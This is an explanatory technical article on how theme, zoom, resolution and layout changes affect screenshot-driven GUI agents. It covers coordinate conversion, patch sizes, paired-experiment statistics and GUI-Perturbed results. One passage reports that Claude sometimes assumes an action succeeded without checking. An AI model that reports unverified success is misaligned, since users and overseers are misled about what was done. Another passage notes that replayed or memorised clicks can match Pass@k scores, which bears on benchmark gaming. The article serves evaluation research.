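# How changes in layout, theme and screen resolution affect GUI agents

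## How a screenshot agent sees a screen and clicks on it

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in software through its graphical user interface (the windows, menus and buttons that people use) by clicking, typing and scrolling. It usually relies on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. A surrounding program captures the screen, sends the picture to the model with the user's request, and turns the reply into mouse and keyboard input. An agent of this kind can work in applications that offer no programming interface, but it depends on how the screen looks.

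The same calendar can appear in light or dark colours, at 70% or 150% zoom, in a window that fills the monitor or sits beside a video call. An appearance change like these alters how an interface looks but not its functions or the task's correct outcome. People adjust to most of these changes without thinking. To find out whether agents do too, researchers keep the task the same and vary the interface's appearance. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) ran agents on six small apps with interchangeable themes and fonts. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) re-rendered web pages with new styles, smaller text and a 70% zoom.

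A change in appearance can cause errors at several points between the screen and the click, some of them outside the model, so this section describes the process in some detail.

### One step, from screenshot to click

Suppose a user types "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday", and the calendar already shows the appointment's editing form. The agent's next step is to click the date field.

The program first captures the screen as a grid of pixels, 1920 by 1080 on an ordinary monitor, and stores each pixel as three numbers for red, green and blue. Some agents also get an accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen that browsers and operating systems produce for assistive software. Ullrich and colleagues gave both the screenshot and the tree to agents that accept text descriptions, while UI-TARS, an open model trained for GUI work, got only screenshots. The tree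 lists the date field whatever its colour, so an agent with a tree has a second way to find the field when the theme changes.

Next, the screenshot is resized if necessary. Models limit how many pixels they accept, and some need image sides that are multiples of a fixed number, so the image they receive often differs in size from the one on the screen. The model's vision component divides the image into square patches and converts each patch, or small group of patches, into a list of numbers called a visual token. The language component then processes these tokens together with the text of the request.

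The model replies in text. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which lets the company's Claude models operate a desktop, a click consists of the action name "left_click" and two numbers, such as 512 and 742, which give the distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. OpenAI's equivalent gives the same information as x and y values. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write a short program that controls the mouse through a library such as PyAutoGUI. When a model clicks by coordinates, it generates the position as a string of digits, much as it would generate a date or a price.

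The program converts those digits into mouse coordinates, moves the pointer there and clicks. The operating system passes the click to whichever element is under the pointer. A click anywhere inside the date field works, even one pixel from the edge, but a click one pixel outside it does nothing or opens something else. The program then takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs no more actions.

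Anthropic's current tool also lets the model return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The developer's program must stop the batch if an action fails. A click on empty space doesn't count as a failure, because the mouse clicked where the model specified. The text that follows then goes to whatever already had keyboard focus. The agent can detect the miss only from the next screenshot, and may overlook it even there, since Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

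### Planning and grounding

Planning is deciding which action to take next, given the task and what has happened so far. Grounding is finding the place on the screen that an instruction or an intended action refers to. In the calendar, planning produces the sequence "open the date field, pick Thursday, press Save", and grounding finds the position of the Save button. Deleting the appointment and never creating the new one is a planning error, while clicking the neighboring Cancel button when the plan was to press Save is a grounding error.

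A log of clicks does not always show whether an agent chose the wrong target or missed the right one. An agent may click Cancel because it aimed at Save and missed, or because it wrongly concluded that the new date was already in place. Wang and colleagues note that failures in multi-step tasks can likewise come from understanding the instruction, locating the element or choosing the action. They therefore test single steps, each with one screenshot, one instruction and one predicted position, and count every error as a grounding failure. Their definition of grounding is broad. Some of their instructions name the target directly ("click the Submit button"), but others describe it by its neighbour ("click the button above X"), which requires some reasoning about language and space to work out what the target is.

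Developers sometimes give the two jobs to two models. GTA1, one of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, can work as the grounding half of a pair, with OpenAI's o3 as the planner. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for advanced workflows, in which a stronger reasoning model plans and a smaller one clicks. In the company's internal tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was the better reasoner. Planning and grounding can evidently come apart even between two models of one family, and so an appearance change could damage either and leave the other alone. (Opus 4.7, the next version, clicked about as precisely as Sonnet.)

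### How many patches a button fills

The three models in *GUI-Perturbed* all descend from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that Alibaba's Qwen team described in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). It rounds each side of an image to a multiple of 28 pixels. Its vision component works on squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges them in fours, so that one visual token covers 28 by 28. For counting purposes that larger square is the patch. A full-HD screenshot comes out like this:

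- width: 1920 ÷ 28 = 68.57, which rounds to 69, and 69 × 28 = 1932 pixels
- height: 1080 ÷ 28 = 38.57, which rounds to 39, and 39 × 28 = 1092 pixels
- patches: 69 × 39 = 2,691

A menu item 24 pixels high covers 0.86 of the height of a 28-pixel patch, if we ignore the resize, which stretches the item by about 1%. At 70% browser zoom, the item shrinks to 16.8 pixels, or 0.6 of the patch's height.

A patch's token carries some information about what lies where inside the square, and the model can name positions finer than a patch. But a smaller item shares its patch with more of its neighbours, which leaves the model fewer numbers for telling them apart. This is a plausible reason why smaller elements should be harder to hit, though it has not yet been demonstrated. Wang and colleagues found that clicks were less accurate at 70% zoom, but zoom changes the position of elements as well as their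 size.

Resizing code usually also limits the total number of pixels. In the open-source library MaxText, the code for a later Qwen model checks whether the rounded image exceeds this limit. If it does, the code computes β = √(height × width ÷ maximum pixels), divides both sides by β and rounds down to the nearest multiple. With Qwen2.5-VL's multiples of 28 and a limit of 1,280 patches, this rule shrinks a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1316×728, or 47 × 26 = 1,222 patches. The menu item then covers 0.58 of a patch at normal zoom, slightly less than it did at 70% zoom without the limit. Because the limit is set in one line of configuration, two laboratories testing the same model on the same screenshots can give it images of quite different sizes.

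Newer models follow other rules. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of video and audio editing tasks, ran Qwen3-VL with image sides rounded to multiples of 32 pixels and a maximum of 12,800 patches. Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* lists limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 patches for the standard tier, and 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches for the high-resolution tier. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At the "original" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts screenshots at full size up to 30,000 patches, and the API rejects anything larger. These rules give the following results for a 1920×1080 screenshot, ignoring the small stretch from rounding.

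| Model and setting | Image size after resizing | Patches | Height of a 24-pixel item, in patches | The same item at 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no ceiling reached | 1932×1092 | 2,691 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ceiling of 1,280 patches | 1316×728 | 1,222 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL, as in *CutVerse* | 1920×1088 | 2,040 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1456×819 | 1,560 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
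| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1920×1080 | 2,691 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 1920×1080 | 2,040 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Within a row, the fractions show how much room a target has left before a change in zoom or resolution shrinks it further. They can't be used to rank the models, because a token from one vision component may hold more information than a token from another.

The rules differ more on larger screens. A 3840×2160 screenshot takes 8,160 of OpenAI's patches and is not shrunk. Claude's high-resolution tier would need it reduced to 2576×1449, and the standard tier to 1456×819, the same size as for a 1920×1080 screen. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 screen, which is only about 5 pixels wide after the developer reduces the screenshot to 1280×720. Claude can use the tool's "zoom" action to request part of the screen at full resolution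 before it clicks.

### What each setting does to the screen

| Setting | Effect on the pixels | Effect on the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Screen resolution | The screenshot has more or fewer pixels; elements keep their size in pixels if display scaling stays the same | More or less fits on the screen; maximised windows grow or shrink and may reflow |
| Display scaling | The screenshot keeps its size; elements grow or shrink | Less or more fits; windows may reflow |
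| Browser zoom | Text, images and controls on the page change size; the browser's own toolbar does not | The page has more or less room to lay itself out and may reflow |
| Font size | Letters change size; icons and pictures often do not | Lines wrap at other points, and buttons and rows stretch or shift |
| Window size | Elements keep their size | The application may reflow; some elements drop out of view |
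| Dark theme | Nearly every colour changes | Usually none |
| High-contrast theme | A few strong colours replace the palette; outlines may appear, and shadows and background images may go | Usually little |

Display scaling, also called DPI scaling, is the operating-system setting that draws interface elements larger or smaller at the same screen resolution. It can almost exactly cancel the effect of a change in resolution on the size of those elements in the screenshot. Shrinking a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819 reduces the 24-pixel menu item to a height of 18.2 pixels. On a 3840×2160 screen at 200% scaling, the item starts at 48 pixels and also ends at 18.2 when the screenshot is shrunk to 1456×819. At 100% scaling on that larger screen, it ends at 9.1 pixels, a third of a patch. A test of "4K resolution" is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't state the scaling setting.

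A page or application reflows when it rearranges itself to fit the available space. Zooming can trigger this just as resizing the window can. In a browser window 1280 pixels wide, a page at 70% zoom is laid out as if it had 1,829 pixels, and at 150% as if it had 853. Below a certain width, many sites switch to a different layout, where three columns become one and a row of links may collapse into a single menu icon. Reaching "Orders" then takes two clicks instead of one, and the first is on an icon that isn't labeled "Orders". This is still an appearance change because the task and its correct outcome are the same, but handling it takes planning as well as grounding.

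The effect of a theme is easier to isolate than the effect of zoom or scaling. If a dark theme leaves every element where it was, the same click is right on both screens. The target is the same size and the image is resized in the same way, so any difference in results must come from the colours or from chance variation in the model's output. In zoom and scaling tests, a difference can have other causes, including faults in the software that moves the mouse.

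### When the click lands in the wrong units

Anthropic calls a mismatch between the coordinate space and the image the model receives the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The conversion that prevents it is one line of arithmetic, with a matching line for height:

mouse x = model's x × (width of the screen in mouse units ÷ width of the image in the model's units)

On a laptop with a high-density display set to 200% scaling, a screenshot might measure 2880×1800 pixels while the mouse tool uses a 1440×900 coordinate space. If the model correctly locates a Save button at (1200, 640) in screenshot pixels, the click should go to 1200 × 1440 ÷ 2880 = 600 across and 640 × 900 ÷ 1800 = 320 down.

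Without the conversion, the program sends the pointer to (1200, 640) in mouse units, which is 1,360 units from the top left corner of the screen. The button is only 680 units from that corner, so the click misses by almost half the width of the screen, even though the model's coordinates were correct for the screenshot. If the button had been in the right or lower half of the screen, the unconverted position would have been outside the display.

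If an experiment compared this program at 100% and 200% scaling, the missing line would do no harm at 100%, where screenshot pixels and mouse units coincide. At 200%, almost every click would miss. The results table would suggest that the model handles display scaling badly, and readers could not tell from it that the missing line was the cause. High-density screens are common enough for this to matter. Anthropic notes that Mac screenshots often have twice the resolution of the screen's coordinates.

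Clicks can also miss in the opposite direction. If a developer sends a 1920×1080 image to a standard-tier Claude model in an ordinary message, the interface shrinks it to 1456×819, and the model returns coordinates for the smaller image. For a button at (1600, 900), it returns (1213, 683). If those coordinates aren't scaled back up, the click lands 387 pixels too far left and 217 pixels too high.

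Both companies now tell developers how to avoid this. In the version of Anthropic's tool current in May 2026, developers declared a display size and the interface shrank oversized screenshots without notice. Results from that version on large screens may therefore be unreliable unless the experimenters resized the screenshots themselves. The present version takes no display size and rejects oversized screenshots with an error, so developers have to resize them and scale the coordinates back. For high-density displays, Anthropic also tells developers to divide the coordinates by the display scale factor. OpenAI recommends "original" detail for screenshots and, after any downscaling, mapping the coordinates back. It reports strong performance with images reduced to 1440×900 or 1600×900. On the laptop above, reducing them to 1440×900 would also make image pixels match mouse units. Neither company's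 size check can catch the laptop error, because the interface has no information about the mouse's units.

Some models avoid part of the problem by giving positions as fractions of the image. Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels of the resized image. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its successor uses a scale from 0 to 1000 for every image size, which the Qwen team chose for robustness to different resolutions and aspect ratios. *CutVerse* converts such an answer to a horizontal screen position by multiplying it by the screen width and dividing by 999. This conversion doesn't depend on the size of the resized image, but it still needs the right screen width. On the laptop, the Save button is at about 417 on the scale. Converting with a width of 1,440 mouse units gives the correct position of 600, while using 2,880 pixels gives 1,200, which misses the button as before.

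Small conversion errors are harder to notice. Suppose a program treats Qwen2.5-VL's coordinates on the 1932×1092 image as positions on the 1920×1080 screen. For a menu item centred 1,000 pixels down the screen, the model correctly outputs 1,011, so the program clicks 11 pixels too low. The click still lands because the item extends 12 pixels below its centre. At 70% zoom, an item centred at the same height extends only 8.4 pixels below its centre, and the click misses. An experimenter would record a drop in the hit rate, the share of predicted clicks that land inside the target's bounding box, and might well attribute it to the model's sensitivity to zoom.

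Anthropic advises developers to draw the predicted clicks over the screenshots, which usually shows why clicks miss. Misses that grow in proportion to the distance from the top left corner point to a unit error, and multiplying each axis by a single factor corrects them all. Rescaling does not help when the model struggles with small targets, where its clicks tend to fall close by, or when it confuses two similar elements and clicks squarely on the wrong one.

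## How an appearance-change experiment is set up and read

To test whether a dark theme makes the calendar agent less reliable, an experimenter can give it the same request, such as "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday", in both the light and dark themes, keeping the appointments, window size and starting screen the same. If the agent succeeds in the light theme and fails in the dark one, the cause may be the theme or chance, since the agent sometimes fails in the light theme too. Telling the two causes apart takes many tasks, and usually several runs of each.

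### The same task on two screens

This design is paired, meaning that each task is run on both the original screen and the changed one. Pairing matters because tasks differ widely in difficulty. If fifty tasks ran in light mode and fifty others in dark mode, the dark group might do worse only because its tasks were harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores which problems each model solved, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

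An appearance-change experiment should compare two screens that differ in only one respect. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) present DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 Android apps in which the task details, stored data, theme and starting screen vary separately. To measure the effect of a theme, they compare two configurations that differ only in theme.

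Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, changed several things together. Their agents worked on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. On one altered desktop the cursor was twice as large, the dock sat at the bottom instead of the left edge, the icons came from another theme and the clock ran on Tokyo time instead of Los Angeles time. Such an experiment can show that everyday differences between computers matter, but not which of them does the damage. (The time zone is hardly a matter of looks at all, since it can change the date.)

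Someone also has to check that the task is still possible. A larger font can push the Save button out of the window, and a badly made theme can put white text on a white background. Wang and colleagues reviewed every item by hand in all four versions of its page, and dropped it if the target's box was wrong or the instruction had become ambiguous in any version. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, had people carry out a sample of the changed tasks. D'Oro and colleagues had millions of configurations and used software to check, for instance, that an account holds enough money for the transfer in the task. Those checks cover the stored data, so they would not catch a button that a theme had made illegible.

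The same software discards configurations in which the task is already complete at the start. An agent that did nothing would pass those on both screens, which would dilute any measured harm. Very easy tasks have much the same effect. In *Affora* (2026), a study of agent-friendly interface design, agents succeeded in every run across sixteen themes and six layouts. This is good evidence that the themes don't block simple tasks, but weak evidence about harder ones, where an agent has less margin for error. Tasks that the agent always fails can't show harm either, because the success rate can't fall any further.

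A change in appearance can also affect the scoring. D'Oro and colleagues query the app's database to check, for example, whether an email was sent, and the theme doesn't affect this check. Wu and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.5, to judge the record of each run. It agreed with human judges on task completion in 94% of a sample that included changed screens. But when a judge relies on screenshots, a theme that causes the agent to make errors might do the same to the judge.

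### Ways of changing the screen

Editing page code gives the finest control. Wang and colleagues inserted style rules and scripts into saved copies of web pages. An edit can shrink only the text, on pages from many sites. But an agent often can't complete the task on a saved page, which limits the test to single clicks, and the program has to locate the target again after each edit. Wu and colleagues edited web pages that agents could still operate, and changed the source code of mobile apps. Any such edit may produce a page that no designer would publish.

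Using an application's own options avoids that risk. Ullrich and colleagues changed themes and fonts this way in their six apps, so that every screen changed consistently and the agent could do the whole task. But a single option can change several things at once. A dark theme may also bring thinner outlines and different icons, in which case a drop in success can't be attributed to the darker colors alone.

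Operating-system settings affect every application at once, and people change them in practice. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests agents on OSWorld tasks under nine kinds of disturbance, including a change of screen resolution. But changing these settings is the least effective way to isolate a single cause, because a new resolution can alter the layout, screenshot resizing and coordinate conversion together.

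Finally, an experimenter can leave the application unchanged and alter the screenshot before the model receives it. The layout, the accessibility tree and the correct click all stay the same, so any systematic effect must come through the image. This method is less realistic than changing the application itself. Inverting the colours imitates a dark theme but also turns photographs into negatives. Shrinking the image imitates the loss of detail at a lower zoom but not the reflow, which can help isolate the cause of a failure. If an agent succeeds with a shrunken screenshot but fails at the matching browser zoom, the new arrangement is a more likely cause than the smaller text.

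### Hits, flips and net change

Tests of single clicks report the hit rate, and tests of whole tasks report the success rate, which is the share of tasks that end in the required state. A change in appearance can affect the two rates differently. If an agent notices its misses and tries again, its hit rate falls but its success rate doesn't. If it never recovers from a miss, its success rate falls more than its hit rate, because a single miss fails the whole task. In a task of ten clicks, for example, a drop in the hit rate from 98% to 95% lowers the success rate from about 82% to 60%.

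A hypothetical experiment has 390 pairs, the number Wang and colleagues used for each comparison. Each pair applies one instruction to an original page and a changed version of it.

| | Hit on the changed page | Miss on the changed page |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit on the original page** | 240 | 37 (b) |
| **Miss on the original page** | 21 (c) | 92 |

The hit rate is 277 ÷ 390 = 71.0% on the original pages and 261 ÷ 390 = 66.9% on the changed ones. The net change is a drop of 4.1 points, or (b − c) ÷ 390, where b is the number of pairs hit only on the original page and c is the number hit only on the changed page. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose result differs between the two pages, (b + c) ÷ 390 = 14.9%.

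If b and c had both been 29, the flip rate would have been the same, but the net change would have been zero. A benchmark table would show no effect, even though the agent had begun to miss 29 targets it used to hit. A user whose daily task is among those 29 would be worse off despite the gains elsewhere.

### McNemar's test

Is a drop of 4.1 points more than chance? The 332 pairs with the same result on both pages can't help to answer this. McNemar's test uses only the 58 flips. If the change does no systematic harm, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin, and b and c should be roughly equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

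χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which allows for counts moving in whole steps while the reference curve is smooth. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that a harmless change would produce a split this lopsided less than about one time in twenty. Here the result is (16 − 1)² ÷ 58 = 3.88, just above the threshold. With 36 losses and 22 gains, it would be 13² ÷ 58 = 2.91, and a drop of 3.6 points would not be significant. So with 390 pairs and a flip rate of about 15%, the observed drop has to reach about 4 points to be significant.

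An unpaired comparison of the same two hit rates would need a drop of more than 6 points. Fewer flips lower the bar further. At a flip rate of 5%, or 20 flips, 15 losses against 5 gains would be enough, a drop of 2.6 points. (For fewer than 25 flips, Wang and colleagues replace the formula with the exact coin-toss probabilities.)

The threshold applies to the observed drop, which chance can push above or below the true drop. An experiment of this size would miss a true drop of 4 points about half the time. For it to detect a drop four times out of five, the true drop would have to be between 5 and 6 points. An experiment with 390 pairs can therefore find "no significant effect" even when the loss is large enough for a user to notice. Running more tests makes false positives more likely. Across twelve independent tests of harmless changes, the chance of at least one significant result is 46%.

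### When identical runs disagree

Agents often get different results on the same task even when nothing on the screen has changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on about 36%, so its results varied between runs on roughly 42%.

Part of the reason is that language models normally choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word, but runs can still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The two runs looked in different places, and only one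 fixed the bug. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can cause such a split. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed that source of variation too, using software that makes the model's arithmetic repeatable, but their agents still solved some tasks in only some runs. A desktop also doesn't behave identically every time.

This chance variation also causes flips. If an agent completes a task half the time, two runs on the same screen will disagree half the time. A flip rate of 15% between light and dark themes therefore means little without the flip rate between two runs in the light theme. McNemar's test remains valid with one run per screen because chance flips are equally likely in either direction. However, they increase the total number of flips, b + c, so the success rate must drop further for the result to be significant.

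Repeated runs reduce this noise, but an analyst can't treat three runs of one task as three separate pairs, because they share the task's difficulty. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two tests that avoid this problem. They applied McNemar's test (without the continuity correction) to whether an agent solved a task in all three runs. They also compared the number of successes per task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account a drop from three successes to two, or from two to one.

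The experiment with the altered desktops compared two sets of three runs. The control set was three runs on the standard desktop. The comparison set was the first of those runs plus one run on each of the two altered desktops.

| Agent | Average success, standard | Average success, with altered desktops | Solved in all three runs, standard | Solved in all three runs, with altered desktops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
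| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's decline was significant, with a net loss of 20 reliably solved tasks. The averages understate this decline because one of the three runs in the comparison used the standard desktop. If the other two runs account for all of Claude's 2.7-point drop, they scored about 4 points lower than the runs they replaced. Kimi was so inconsistent on the standard desktop that it had few reliably solved tasks to lose.

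### How many runs are enough

Agents are usually run three times per task, and D'Oro and colleagues show that three runs establish little about any one configuration. The standard textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval, the range meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time, is unreliable with so few runs. After three successes in three runs, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, this interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. It runs from 44% to 100% for three successes in three runs, and from 84% to 100% for twenty in twenty. Their own tests used 20 runs.

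They also estimated how much of the variation between configurations of the same task was real. At three runs, almost all of it was chance, and the real differences had a standard deviation of only about 5 points. When they changed only the theme, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 moved by 16 points on average, up or down. This average ignores direction, so chance variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. On a task that an agent completes half the time, two sets of 20 runs in the *same* theme would differ by about 13 points on average. Like a flip rate, the 16-point figure shows instability, and it needs a same-theme comparison before the change can be attributed to the theme.

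For the average over a whole benchmark the requirements are milder. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found that the best and worst runs of one agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The typical standard deviation of a single run's score was σ = 1.5 points. To detect a difference of δ points at the 5% level with a probability of 80%, each condition needs about

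n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

runs. That comes to 36 runs for a difference of 1 point, 9 for 2 points and 2 for 5 points. With 100 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, σ would rise to about 3.4, and the 5-point difference would take 8 runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) gives higher figures, between 5 and 23 runs for a gap of 3.4 points, depending on the benchmark. It compares methods for automatically improving agents, though, and there each run produces a new agent, which adds variation that a theme test doesn't have.

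More runs can't make up for too few tasks. Twenty runs of one calendar task give a very good estimate of the success rate on that task, but almost no information about performance on email tasks. D'Oro and colleagues tested this with the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random. When they redrew only the runs, the resulting intervals contained the true benchmark score 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the tasks too raised it to 95%.

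### What Pass@3 hides

Wu and colleagues ran each task three times on the clean and the changed interface. Their main measure, Pass@3, counts a task as solved if at least one of the three runs succeeds. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, Pass@3 is 1 − (1 − p)³.

Suppose an appearance change lowers p, the chance that a single run succeeds, from 60% to 45% on every task. Someone who runs each task once sees successes fall by a quarter and failures rise from 40% to 55%. Pass@3 falls by only about a ninth, from 94% to 83%. The share of tasks that succeed in all three runs, which matters more to someone who repeats a task every day, drops from 22% to 9%.

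The distortion depends on the agent's initial success rate. When a strong agent's success rate per run falls from 100% to 67%, its Pass@3 falls by less than 4 points. But when a weak agent's rate falls by only 5 points, from 10% to 5%, its Pass@3 falls by 13 points, from 27% to 14%. Pass@3 is therefore a poor basis for ranking agents by robustness. Evaluators can calculate the ordinary success rate from the same three runs.

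D'Oro and colleagues object to using the measure for GUI agents at all. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and discard the failures. A failed run in a real application can't always be discarded, because the agent may already have sent an email or transferred money.

They also proved that on a benchmark where every task always starts from the same state and responds in the same way, Pass@k (success in at least one of k runs) equals the expected score of a script that records one successful run per task and replays its clicks without reading the screen. Such a script scored 71.1% on OSWorld, against 70.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose runs it replayed. On DigiWorld, where the data, theme and starting screen vary, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. A dark theme that leaves every button in place wouldn't affect the script. An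 agent that has memorised where things are could likewise pass a theme test without reading much of the screen, then fail when the buttons move.

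## Browser zoom, restyled pages and smaller text: the GUI-Perturbed tests

An agent that relies on remembered positions should fail when a page shrinks or its buttons change places. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues tested models on saved web pages with each of these changes, and with a third that shrank only the text. Only zooming out to 70% clearly lowered the hit rate, by 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the model and the wording of the instruction. They conclude that the models had memorised positions, but zooming out also makes every target smaller, which could cause the same drop.

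### Four versions of each page

The pages come from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people carried out on real websites, with a saved copy of the page at each step. Wang and colleagues chose 390 steps, each with one correct element to click. They opened the saved pages in an automated browser and took a screenshot of each in four versions:

- Original: the page as saved.
- Zoomed: the whole page at 70% of its size.
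- Restyled: a randomly chosen theme replaces the page's styling, and a script shuffles the order of buttons and other elements. The themes include neobrutalism (thick outlines, flat loud colours) and glassmorphism (translucent panels).
- Smaller text: each font shrinks to 80% of its size, with a minimum of 11 pixels.

The minimum makes the text change a mild one. It even enlarges very small print.

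| Original font size | In the smaller-text version | At 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| 14 pixels | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| 12 pixels | 11 | 8.4 |
| 10 pixels | 11 | 7 |

Every version comes with a direct instruction, which names the target, and a relational one, which describes it by its neighbour. The program writes the relational instruction after altering the page, using the nearest interactive element as the landmark. Shuffling the page can change which element is nearest, so the relational instruction can change along with the appearance. The direct instruction stays the same, so it is the cleaner test of restyling.

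The three models have about 7 billion parameters each. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with added training on GUI data. GTA1-7B is built from UI-TARS-1.5 with added reinforcement learning that rewards clicks that land on the target. On ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding benchmark that shows each screen in only one form, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 88.8%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 89.7% and GTA1-7B scores 92.4%.

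Each model attempted every item twice, once after writing a short line of reasoning and once without. Three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning modes give 12 comparisons with the original pages for each alteration.

### What zoom did to the hit rate

These are the hit rates, averaged over the two reasoning modes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Instruction | Original page | 70% zoom | Drop in points |
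|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Direct | 86.9% (83.6–90.0) | 83.6% (79.9–87.2) | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Relational | 45.0% (40.1–49.9) | 40.1% (35.3–45.0) | 4.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Direct | 91.0% (88.1–93.8) | 84.9% (81.3–88.3) | 6.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Relational | 35.0% (30.4–39.7) | 29.6% (25.0–34.2) | 5.4 |
| GTA1 | Direct | 92.8% (90.3–95.3) | 89.2% (86.0–92.2) | 3.6 |
| GTA1 | Relational | 65.8% (61.0–70.4) | 57.8% (52.9–62.7) | 7.9 |

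The two intervals overlap in every row, but they don't account for each model being tested on the same items with and without zoom. McNemar's test does, and it found a significant drop in 9 of the 12 comparisons: all four for UI-TARS-1.5, three for GTA1 and two for Qwen2.5-VL. If zoom had no effect, chance would produce fewer than one significant result on average.

With direct instructions, GTA1's misses rose from 7.2 to 10.8 per 100 clicks. At those rates, an agent that never recovers from a miss would see its success rate on ten-click tasks fall from 47% to 32%.

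The extra GUI training did not make the models more robust to zoom. Averaged over both kinds of instruction, Qwen2.5-VL lost 4.1 points and the two specialised models lost 5.8 each. These results are not enough to conclude that the training made the models more sensitive, because there is only one trained model for each recipe. According to *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), a study of how grounding benchmarks score clicks, repeating the training with another random seed can change a model's ScreenSpot-v2 score by up to 2.6 points.

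The drop from browser zoom looks stable. In two evaluations by Wang and colleagues, zoom lowered UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy by 6.2 and then 5.6 points with direct instructions, and by 5.4 points both times with relational ones. Fine-tuning the model on 6,500 to 25,000 altered pages did not raise accuracy on average, and the model still lost 5.4 to 6.0 points under zoom. The fine-tuning method trained only 0.042% as many parameters as the model has.

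### Many flips, little net change

The other two alterations also changed many individual results, but the gains nearly cancelled the losses. The counts for each alteration cover all 12 comparisons, or 4,680 pairs.

| Change to the page | Hit became miss | Miss became hit | Flip rate | Net drop in points | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
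| Restyled | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

By flip rate, restyling was almost as disruptive as zoom. By net change, it did less than a quarter of the damage.

Wang and colleagues do not report a flip rate for two runs on identical pages, so part of the 15% may not come from the alterations. Very small alterations can also cause this many flips. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) added a 28-pixel border to the screenshots of ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark with small targets in professional software. The border turned 7.3% of GTA1's predictions from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right, so 15.1% flipped while the hit rate rose slightly.

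### Did restyling do any harm?

Eleven of the 12 tests showed no significant harm from restyling, but a single test could detect only drops of about 3.5 to 5 points or more.

Pooling the 12 comparisons gives a more sensitive test. Across them, 378 results were worse with restyling and 320 were better, so McNemar's formula gives (58 − 1)² ÷ 698 = 4.65, above the threshold of 3.84. Restyling did harm by this calculation, but the formula assumes that the 4,680 pairs are independent. They come from only 390 screens, each counted 12 times, so a theme that makes one button hard to recognise can produce several of the losses.

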